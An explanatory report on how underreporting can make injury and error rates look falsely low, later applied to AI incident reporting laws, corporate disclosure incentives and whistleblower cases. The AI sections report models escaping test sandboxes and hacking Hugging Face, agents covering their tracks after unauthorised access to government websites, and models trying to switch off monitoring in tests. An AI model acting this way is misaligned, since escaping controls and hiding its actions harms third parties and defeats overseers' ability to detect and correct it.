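4.0 ÷ 0.8 = 5.0

2.0 ÷ 0.5 = 4.0

The company's recorded rate has halved, but its workers are getting hurt only 20% less often. If reporting had stayed at 80%, the recorded rate would have fallen to 3.2.

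More generally, with 1 for the earlier year and 2 for the later one:

λ₂ ÷ λ₁ = (r₂ ÷ r₁) × (p₁ ÷ p₂)

Underreporting distorts the trend in accident rates only when the share of injuries reported changes. A company that logs 30% of its injuries every year greatly understates its injury rate but still gets the trend right. If another company's share slips from 95% to 70%, its records are more complete than the first company's, but they would show a decline even if the true rate stayed the same. Showing that a decline is false therefore requires evidence that the share has changed, not just that many injuries go unrecorded.

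In the example, if the reporting probability had fallen to 40%, the true rate would still be 5.0, and the whole improvement would be due to lower reporting. If it had fallen to 30%, the true rate would have risen by about a third, to about 6.7, even though the recorded rate fell.

### Comparing minor injuries with deaths

Almost every work death is officially counted, so a change in the death rate mostly reflects a change in how many people die. If reported minor injuries halve while deaths stay level, workers may have stopped reporting some of them.

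In *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa*, Mendeloff and Burns (2013) compared construction deaths and nonfatal injuries across US states, using federal data from 2003 onward, and found a mismatch of this kind. According to EHS Today, Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee had the fewest nonfatal injuries and the most deaths. Arizona, California, Maine, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin had the opposite pattern.

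Underreporting is a simpler explanation for states with few recorded injuries but many deaths, because it is hard to think of a way of building houses that prevents cuts and sprains but kills more people. It also fits other differences between these states and those with the opposite pattern. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) describes the states with few recorded injuries as mostly southern, with lower workers' compensation benefits, lower wages and weaker unions. Workers there have less to gain from reporting a cut hand and probably less protection if they do. The states with many recorded injuries and few deaths carried out more inspections, which could both prevent deaths and make employers keep better logs.

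Compensation benefits explained only part of the pattern. Better benefits may also turn minor cases into ones with days away from work, because a worker with a sore back can afford to stay at home.

Mendeloff and Burns left out deaths from highway crashes, public transportation and violence. These causes made up 25% to 30% of construction deaths but only about 5% of the nonfatal cases that involved days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer, according to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*. Including these deaths could have made building sites look dangerous in a state where builders drive long distances on rural roads.

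Ranking these states by nonfatal injuries would give roughly the reverse of ranking them by deaths. A study of whether a state's safety program works could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used.

### Why minor and fatal accidents can diverge anyway

Minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018), in *Accident types and barrier failures in the construction industry*, studied 176 accidents in Norway and found that the common types of accident varied with severity, because the hazards and the amount of energy involved were different. A hammer hitting a thumb, for example, involves much less energy than a person falling from a roof. A contractor who buys everyone better gloves could therefore halve the site's minor injuries without preventing any deaths, and the figures would look the same as if workers had started hiding minor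 injuries.

Something like this seems to have happened in Finland. Eye injuries in construction fell sharply soon after the law began to require protective glasses, according to the Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries' *In the construction industry, significant results have been achieved* (2015). The Confederation represents employers and has an interest in good news, but the explanation is believable, because glasses stop flying chips and workers had no obvious reason to start hiding eye injuries and not others. The Confederation also admitted that 2015 had been a bad year for deaths, but glasses don't prevent deaths from causes such as falls off scaffolds.

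One way to detect underreporting is to compare serious and minor injuries from the same cause. If a company's ladders lead to as many broken legs as before but only half as many sprained ankles, better ladders are an unlikely explanation. Another way is to check whether the remaining reports look more serious on average, since underreporting should remove the mildest cases first. In Finnish construction, the proportion of accidents that kept people off work for less than four days grew instead. This is some evidence against a rise in underreporting, although employers could produce the same pattern by bringing injured people back to work sooner.

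Deaths are also too rare to be useful to most employers. If a state averages 20 construction deaths a year, the yearly count will usually vary between 12 and 29 by chance alone, so nobody could detect a real fall of 20% from one year to the next. A company with 500 workers may go decades without a death whether its reporting is honest or not.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used a group of injuries that is broader than deaths alone but still relatively hard to hide. With advice from a physician, she defined traumatic injuries as deaths, amputations, fractures, burns, crushings, cuts and similar injuries with visible effects. She classed all other injuries, such as strained backs, as nontraumatic. Her data covered 2,645 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010 and included only 353 deaths but 29,229 traumatic injuries, which is enough to see a trend.

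Total injuries per hour worked fell steadily over those years, but the rate of traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns, stayed roughly level. This suggests that much of the fall came from fewer reports of injuries that are easier to hide or dispute. However, machines that spare miners from heavy lifting could also have reduced back injuries without preventing burns, so the figures do not prove that miners were hiding more injuries. Some traumatic injuries can also go unreported, since a miner can wrap a small cut in a rag and keep working.

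### Recessions and the fear of losing a job

Another approach is to find something that changes workers' willingness to report but has little effect on how dangerous their work is. If Boone and van Ours are right that workers hide accidents to protect their jobs, recorded accidents should fall when unemployment rises, but deaths should not, because reporting a death does not depend on the victim.

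They tested this with 314 annual observations from 16 countries between 1975 and 2001, allowing for each country's usual accident rate and its long-term trend. When unemployment rose by 10%, for example from 8.0% to 8.8% of the workforce, nonfatal accidents fell by about 3%. By the same estimate, doubling unemployment would be associated with about 20% fewer nonfatal accidents. Deaths barely changed, and the margin of error for that estimate appears too narrow to include an effect as large as the one on nonfatal accidents.

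Work might really become safer in a recession, because people work shorter hours and firms hire fewer beginners. Boone and van Ours therefore added average working hours and the change in employment to their calculations. Neither made a significant difference to accidents, and the effect of unemployment stayed about the same.

A comparison of unemployment benefits also supports the explanation that workers report fewer accidents when they fear losing their jobs. The link between unemployment and recorded accidents was about twice as strong in countries with low benefits as in countries with high ones. Generous benefits make losing a job less frightening without making factories any safer in a recession.

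The countries counted accidents in very different ways. Germany, Ireland and Italy included only those that led to at least four days off work, so a cut that needed four stitches would not usually have counted. If unemployment affects the reporting of injuries that serious, it may affect the reporting of smaller ones even more. The comparison with deaths also has the weakness described above, since a recession could reduce the hurried mistakes that lead to sprains without reducing the falls and collapses that kill people.

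Boone and van Ours concluded that a rising accident rate in a boom is no reason to launch a safety campaign, and that safety officials should encourage people to report minor accidents when unemployment is high. Encouraging reports is sensible, but the advice about safety campaigns goes too far for any particular workplace. A factory that has just hired 200 beginners may well have become more dangerous, even if such effects are too small to see in national figures.

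Boone and colleagues later found a similar pattern within Austrian firms, where workers were less likely to report a moderate accident when dismissals at their own firm seemed likely. A manager who announces layoffs should therefore expect the reported accident rate to fall within months, even if the work is no safer.

### Union and nonunion coal mines

Unions make it safer for workers to report injuries, but they also try to prevent injuries, so a comparison of total injuries mixes the two effects. Morantz separated them by checking whether the difference between union and nonunion mines varied with how hard an injury is to hide. The table gives her main estimates, which adjust for mine size, location, past penalties and other differences.

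| Type of injury | How easy to hide or dispute | Rate at union mines compared with nonunion mines |
|---|---|---|
| Nontraumatic | Easiest | 35% higher |
| All injuries | Fairly easy | 15% higher |
| Traumatic | Harder | 24% lower |
| Deaths | Almost impossible | 65% lower |

Morantz's results make most sense if union mines were safer and their miners also reported more of the injuries that are easy to leave out. More dangerous mines should have had more deaths and fractures as well as more back injuries, while mines that were safer but reported injuries no differently should have had fewer of all three. The size of the reduction in deaths is uncertain, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, because there were so few deaths.

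Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a mine that lost its union would record about 13% fewer injuries but have about 31% more traumatic ones. Its owner could then win a safety award even though the mine had become more dangerous. The example is relevant because the share of active mines with a union fell from 18.4% in 1993 to 8.9% in 2010.

Morantz could not observe such a change directly. Only about 6% of the mines gained or lost a union, and over half of those went through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in production, at about the same time. She therefore compared different mines, which may have differed in ways she could not measure. Union miners were older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 against 45.5 for nonunion miners, so they may have had more bad backs to report. But some research suggests that older workers are more likely to die in accidents, so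 age is a poor explanation for the lower death rate at union mines. Some unions may also have encouraged exaggerated claims, which would raise the nontraumatic rate at union mines however honestly nonunion mines reported.

### When the definition of an injury changes

A recorded accident rate can fall suddenly when the recording rules change, even if no one hides injuries. Until the end of 2001, OSHA counted closing a cut with a butterfly bandage, an adhesive strip, as medical treatment, so US employers had to record the injury. From January 2002, OSHA counted it as first aid, and employers could leave the same cut out of their logs.

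*Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004) describes several changes to the rules for recording injuries. An injury that flared up again after 30 days used to count as a new case, but under the new rules an employer could often treat it as the old one, which should have lowered the count. Other changes raised the count. For example, hospitals had previously logged an accidental needle stick only if it led to medical treatment, but now they had to log any that might have involved another person's blood. In 2002 hospitals recorded more injuries than any other industry, overtaking restaurants and bars.

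The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned people not to compare 2002 with earlier years because the recordkeeping rules had changed. It could not measure the effect of the change because no employer had kept two logs at once, one under the old rules and one under the new. The national rate fell from 6.1 in 2000 to 5.7 in 2001 and 5.3 in 2002, so the drop was the same in the year before the change as in the year of the change. The new rules may have had little overall effect, or they may have hidden a pause in the decline.

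A much bolder estimate is that changes in recordkeeping account for 83% of the fall in recorded cases between 1992 and 2003, from 6.8 million a year to 4.4 million. From 1992 to 1994 the number fell by only about 0.5% a year. At that pace, it would have dropped by about 400,000 by 2003 instead of 2.4 million. The estimate attributes the other 2 million to the 2002 rules and to a change in 1995, when OSHA began to collect injury data by mail, which may have led employers to expect fewer on-site checks of their records.

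This calculation depends almost entirely on the first three years, which are too few to establish a trend. The margin of error for the early trend runs from a fall of about 3% a year to a rise of about 2%. If cases had been falling by 3% a year from the start, the number would have dropped by nearly 2 million by 2003 even without the changes in recordkeeping, which would then explain less than a fifth of the decline.

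The timing also casts doubt on the estimate. The decline became steeper in 2001, and the estimate assumes that employers already applied the new rules to that year's injuries when they submitted their figures in early 2002. But according to Wiatrowski, the old series ended with the 2001 data and employers followed the new rules during 2002. A recession also began in 2001, which on Boone and van Ours's account could have reduced reporting without any new rule. Changes in recordkeeping probably explain some of the decline, but the 83% figure is unreliable.

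Türkiye is a clearer case, in which the recorded rate rose. Between 2007 and 2012, recorded injuries fell from 948 to 627 per 100,000 workers. The country then introduced a new safety law, and the rate rose to 2,864 by 2019, according to *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*. By 2024 it was 4,316. Work in Türkiye is very unlikely to have become almost seven times as dangerous in 12 years, especially after a new safety law. Most of the rise must reflect better recording, and the 2012 figure must have left out most injuries. Recorded occupational diseases rose much less, from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2012 to 5.2 in 2024, perhaps because a disease that develops over 20 years is harder to connect to a job than a crushed hand.

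A government that judged the law by recorded injuries would have repealed it. The decline before 2012 is just as suspect, because if employers were leaving out that many injuries, even a small change in their reporting habits could have caused the decline.

### Records that the employer does not control

The most direct check is to count the same injuries from another source. Reilly and colleagues checked how many hospitalized workers Michigan employers had reported by matching the employers' reports with records from the state's 134 hospitals. They matched each worker's name, company, date of injury and type of injury. Because employers don't control hospital records, an injury that an employer concealed would still appear in them.

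A single comparison like this gives a reporting probability for one period, so researchers would have to repeat it to test a trend. Suppose hospitals treat 1,000 injured workers in one year and employers report 436 of them. Five years later, hospitals treat 900 and employers report 270. Employers' reports have fallen by 38% but hospital cases by only 10%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a fall in reporting. Hospitals miss some cases too. Researchers can use the overlap between the hospital and employer lists to estimate how many cases appear on neither, a method called capture-recapture.

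Nationally, emergency departments treated about 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003. Over the same years, the number of cases recorded by private employers fell from 6.2 million to 4.4 million. Since the workforce had grown, the emergency figures mean that the risk to each worker fell slightly, but by much less than the rate of recorded cases. Part of the gap must come from the 2002 rules, which removed some minor cases from employers' logs even though emergency departments still treated them.

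These records can also mislead. A worker who is afraid to report an injury to the employer may also tell the nurse that the injury happened at home. If a new walk-in clinic opens nearby, emergency departments will treat fewer cut hands even if just as many people cut themselves. An outside record is most useful when the causes of its gaps are unrelated to the causes of gaps in the employer's log. Audits often fail this test, as GAO found when it looked at how OSHA's inspectors relied on documents that employers supplied.

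### Why better hospital units can report more errors

In all these methods, a higher count may be a sign of honesty. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. The detected error rate was higher in units whose members gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. Edmondson had expected to find fewer errors in units with good leadership and teamwork.

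She concluded that the detected error rate depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. She thought willingness could matter more where errors have serious consequences.

The units differed greatly in how their managers treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes some units as authoritarian and punitive, and quotes a nurse who "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after an error. In more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson calls this atmosphere psychological safety, meaning that people don't fear humiliation or punishment for admitting an error. The units could be in the same hospital and have the same official policy on errors, so a hospital-wide average could hide the difference.

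Suppose nurses in one unit make 100 drug errors a year and report 30 of them. A new manager stops punishing people for errors, and the nurses start to report 60% of them. The reports lead the pharmacy to separate two drugs with similar labels, and errors fall to 80 a year. The unit now reports 48 errors a year, 60% more than before, although actual errors have fallen by 20%. A hospital director who looks only at the reported count might replace the manager.

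Edmondson's study covered only eight units, so a couple of unusual ones could have produced the result. Units with good managers might also care for sicker patients who need more drugs, which gives nurses more chances to make mistakes. In other hospitals, by contrast, nursing units that paid close attention to possible errors reported fewer of them, particularly where nurses trusted their manager. A rising count is therefore no more reliable a sign of safety than a falling one. The study is still valuable because it shows how easily a comparison of recorded errors can rank units in the wrong order.

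Aviation has gone further by rewarding people for reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a confidential report, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the information. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot sent the report within 10 days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

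Reporting an injury often puts a worker at risk of punishment, whereas reporting an honest mistake reduces that risk for a pilot. NASA also has no power to punish the pilot, which makes the promise easier to believe than one from a supervisor.

When a system protects pilots who report their mistakes, the number of reports is almost useless as a measure of safety. It can rise because more pilots have heard about the protection, or because a controller has noticed their mistakes. NASA warns against using the number to estimate how common a problem is. But airlines and regulators can still learn from the reports about a confusing runway sign before two planes collide there, and nobody's bonus depends on keeping the number low.

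### Declines that look real

Some falling accident rates pass these tests fairly well. In Finland, the number of accidents per million hours worked fell by half between 1980 and 1996 and then stayed about the same for a decade, according to SAK's *Statistics 2005-2006*. SAK is a federation of trade unions, so it had little reason to flatter employers. Deaths also fell until the mid-1990s and then leveled off. If the accident rate had fallen because workers were hiding more injuries, it would be quite a coincidence that deaths fell in the same years.

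Part of the Finnish decline may still reflect a fall in reporting. Boone and van Ours point out that recorded accidents in Finland dropped sharply in the early 1990s as unemployment soared. But if the main cause had been workers not reporting accidents for fear of losing their jobs, the rate should have risen again as unemployment fell later in the decade, and it did not.

In South Australia, both injury claims and deaths gradually declined between 2000 and 2014. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* suggests several reasons, including better prevention, automation and stricter rules on who could receive compensation. Stricter rules would reduce claims but not deaths, so they cannot explain the whole decline. The number of manufacturing workers also fell by about 18% while the number in community services rose by about 10%, so part of the decline probably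 came from a shift to less dangerous jobs.

The fall in recorded US injuries and illnesses probably reflects both fewer accidents and less reporting. Between 1992 and 2003, deaths in the private sector fell by about 8% even though employment grew, so work became less deadly. But recorded injuries and illnesses fell by about 36%, and neither deaths nor emergency visits fell nearly as much.

Since then the recorded rate has fallen further, from 5.3 in 2002 to 2.3 in 2024. For underreporting to explain all of this, the share of injuries that are recorded would have had to fall by more than half, for example from 60% to 26%. A drop that large seems unlikely, though estimates of the undercount vary too much to rule it out. If the share had instead fallen by a more plausible amount, for example from 60% to 45%, the true injury rate would have dropped by about 42% rather than the recorded 57%.

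## Who reports AI incidents, and what does reporting cost them?

The companies that build AI systems usually know the most about what goes wrong with them, but the law rarely requires them to tell anyone. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report their worst incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Developers also disclose some incidents by choice, as OpenAI did in summer 2026. California sued it over that incident less than four months later. Employees who speak up risk their jobs and perhaps some of the value of their shares. Several people have accused AI companies of punishing them for raising safety concerns, but none of these cases proves that a company punished someone for reporting an incident.

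### Four kinds of record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, though laws and databases define the term differently. Some laws require developers to report incidents to a government, much as OSHA requires employers to report amputations. Separate federal rules cover crashes involving self-driving cars.

Developers also disclose incidents voluntarily. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off test environment. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this even though no rule required it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later.

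Mandatory reports and voluntary disclosures are the closest equivalents to an employer's injury log, because the developer counts its own incidents in both. A developer could therefore make either record look better by reporting fewer incidents.

Other organizations, such as the OECD (an association of mostly wealthy countries), compile databases from news stories. An August 2026 entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Counting every entry as an accident would therefore include a disputed reorganization. Such databases can include incidents that companies never announced, but their totals depend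 on how much journalists write about AI.

Developers also publish test results in the documents that accompany new models. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 5 of 1,000 tests, the developer should expect about 50 attempts in 10,000 such tests, even though the model is no more dangerous. These results are closer to crash-test data than to accident reports, but a test can also cause a real incident. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and ended on another company's servers.

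### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models," those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or gets hurt as a result.
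- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

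Only the last of these can apply when nobody gets hurt and the damage is limited. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was harmed. It also would not usually have to report an AI agent that wiped a company's customer database and caused $3 million in damage. An injury log with similar rules would include deaths and some crushed hands but leave out nearly every cut that needed stitches.

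The state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold either (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so OpenAI could have said nothing about it without breaking the reporting rule.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days after discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use to report incidents, so an engineer at a company that an AI agent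 had attacked could file a report even if the developer did not.

A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Each fine is therefore at most 0.2% of revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, the public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. Even afterward, the annual reports may not show which company's count has risen or fallen.

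OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent's evasion of controls only on OpenAI's own network.

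A state report in November also recommended wider incident reporting, along with mandatory independent testing. The announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), mentioned dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

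### New York, the European Union and voluntary promises

The table compares California's rules with those in New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
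| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for some employees | General state law | General EU whistleblower law |

New York originally planned much larger fines, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the state cut them in the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The state kept a 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's, but the difference may matter less than it seems. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the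 final rules work this way, a company could spend six weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and still have three days to report it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A code of practice that several large developers have signed adds reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face looks closer to that category than to anything on California's list. Like California, the EU does not appear to have published how many reports it has received.

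Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of these state laws may not survive. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

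The federal government has instead relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety pledge that Trump called "morally binding."

### What a company risks by disclosing

After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for more information about its security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reports also emerged of a federal investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security and that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were.

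The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's security and public statements, not its decision to disclose the attack, though managers at other AI companies might conclude that they should keep quiet about their own incidents. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might have revealed the attack, and OpenAI would then have had to explain its silence as well as the attack. The investigation does not seem to have stopped OpenAI from disclosing, since it was still revealing further incidents in early October.

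A company's decision depends heavily on the chance that someone else will find out. As an invented example, suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in legal fees, lost customers and extra security. If it hid the incident and outsiders discovered it, the scandal would cost $80 million plus any fine. With q as the chance of discovery, disclosure is cheaper when

q × ($80 million + fine) > $20 million

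Without a fine, the developer saves money by disclosing if the chance of discovery is above 25%. California's maximum fine of $1 million lowers that threshold only to 24.7%. If the developer had $20 billion in revenue and expected the EU's maximum fine, which would be $600 million, the threshold would fall to about 3%. Regulators may rarely impose the maximum, but a fine that grows with revenue can be large enough to affect the decision.

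Outsiders are more likely to discover some incidents than others. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, that company has its own logs, but when an agent reads files it shouldn't on the developer's own network, the developer may hold all the evidence. As with minor injuries, the easiest incidents to hide are those that no one else has a record of.

A developer may also fail to notice an incident. On October 1 a cybersecurity firm, Asymmetric Security, said OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorized access to government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A worker who cuts a hand knows about the injury, but if an agent deletes the evidence of what it did, the company may not know there is anything to report.

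Developers risk less by reporting incidents to California because customers and investors do not see the confidential reports. But the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 offers no immunity in return for reporting, so a developer that reports an incident may be giving regulators evidence against itself. In aviation, by contrast, pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension by promptly reporting an honest mistake.

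A company planning to sell shares to the public has reasons both to hide incidents and to disclose them. OpenAI was preparing a stock-market listing in 2026, and news of an escaped model could lower the price investors would pay. But a company that sells shares has to tell investors about important risks, and they may sue if they find out it hid a serious incident. The pressure to disclose is probably weaker for small incidents, because managers can more easily argue that those would not matter to investors.

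Companies also have better reasons to disclose than fear of discovery. A warning can help others fix the same weakness before an agent exploits it, and customers may trust a company more if it admits mistakes early. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so concealing an incident while advertising a model as safe could break the law even if the incident did not have to be reported.

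Developers may find it easier to disclose when their rivals do. Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures within days of OpenAI's, perhaps because the news led them to search their records, or because a company attracts less blame when others have problems too. This may also help explain why OpenAI wanted a broader law. If every large developer had to report such attacks, OpenAI would no longer look worse than its competitors just for being more open.

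### What employees have to lose

Many employees of AI companies own shares, which can discourage reporting in the same way as a crew's shared bonus. Suppose 5,000 employees each hold shares worth $1 million, and news of an incident lowers the share price by 1%. The person who revealed it would lose $10,000, but the employees together would lose $50 million and might resent the colleague who reported it.

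The pressure is probably weaker than for the 20-person crew, because a small AI incident may not affect the share price, particularly if the company reports it confidentially. The share price also depends on the company's long-term reputation, so some employees may believe that honesty benefits them financially.

In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the agreements. People who signed had a strong financial reason not to mention incidents, though nobody has shown that the agreements concealed a particular incident.

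A month later, current and former AI company employees signed an open letter calling whistleblower protections inadequate. The protections mostly covered illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were unregulated. Some feared retaliation because of earlier cases in the industry, according to The Verge Today.

SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and tell the employee each month what they have done in response.

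These employees have stronger rights than most workers who report injuries. They can go to court themselves, which section 11(c) does not allow, and may recover their legal fees. If they show that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But the special rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. A programmer in another department who noticed that an agent had escaped would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. If the incident was too small to be reportable, the programmer might not be protected,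 because nothing illegal may have happened.

Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The special rules protect disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers. They also omit the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident portal, although the general law protects reports of suspected violations to any government agency. An employee who discovers an escaped agent might reasonably want to consult a lawyer before deciding where to report it.

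### Have companies punished people for reporting incidents?

The most prominent dispute began on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. The Straits Times reports that all three had recently posted about AI safety. In September, one of them wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI disputes this, saying an investigation confirmed that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policies, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

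Fairfax told OSHA's investigators to check whether the employer punishes other people for the same behavior, and that test is useful here. OpenAI's explanation becomes more convincing if it has also dismissed uncritical employees who mishandled similar information, while the researchers' account becomes more convincing if it usually only warns such employees. Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI would have punished them for their views on safety rather than for reporting an incident.

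Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit he filed against the company in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety while building its chatbot, Grok. According to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the complaint, he worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

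Kim's complaint also mentions an incident in which Grok publicly compared itself to Hitler, which xAI could hardly have hidden. If Kim's account is correct, the company punished him for warning about risks, which could still discourage colleagues from reporting incidents that have already happened. He left in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he could not rely on its protections.

An earlier case is more closely connected to an incident. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that he had sent board members a memo about weak security after a major security incident, and that the company had given this as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised did not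 lead to his departure. It is hard to know which account is right without the company's internal records.

Other complaints are less directly about incident reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Neither the complaint nor the resignation is evidence that a company hid an incident.

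As with injuries, the small number of documented cases is not very reassuring, since fear may have kept employees from reporting. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual summary of employees' reports under SB 53's whistleblower rules. If the first summary covers only two or three reports, employees may have seen little to report, raised their concerns inside the company, or doubted that the law would protect their jobs.

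## Could a falling count of AI incidents be a reporting artifact?

It could be, but no AI developer appears to have published a falling count of its own incidents yet. The public databases, which rely mostly on news stories, show incidents rising. If a developer announces a decline, the workplace evidence will be a good reason to ask whether the developer is reporting a smaller share of its incidents. That evidence alone cannot show whether it is, because AI incidents differ from minor workplace injuries in ways that could raise or lower the count.

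### Is any developer's count falling?

To show a decline, a developer would have to count the same kinds of incident in the same way for several years. No such series is known. California keeps the reports it receives confidential, and the EU does not appear to have published totals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the escapes of summer 2026 in separate announcements, not as part of a regular count.

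The closest available data are OpenAI's content moderation figures. OpenAI publishes how many notices it receives under an EU law on online content, how often it acts on its own initiative, and how much material it reports to the US center for missing and exploited children. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined these figures and found that the count grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by about 12%.

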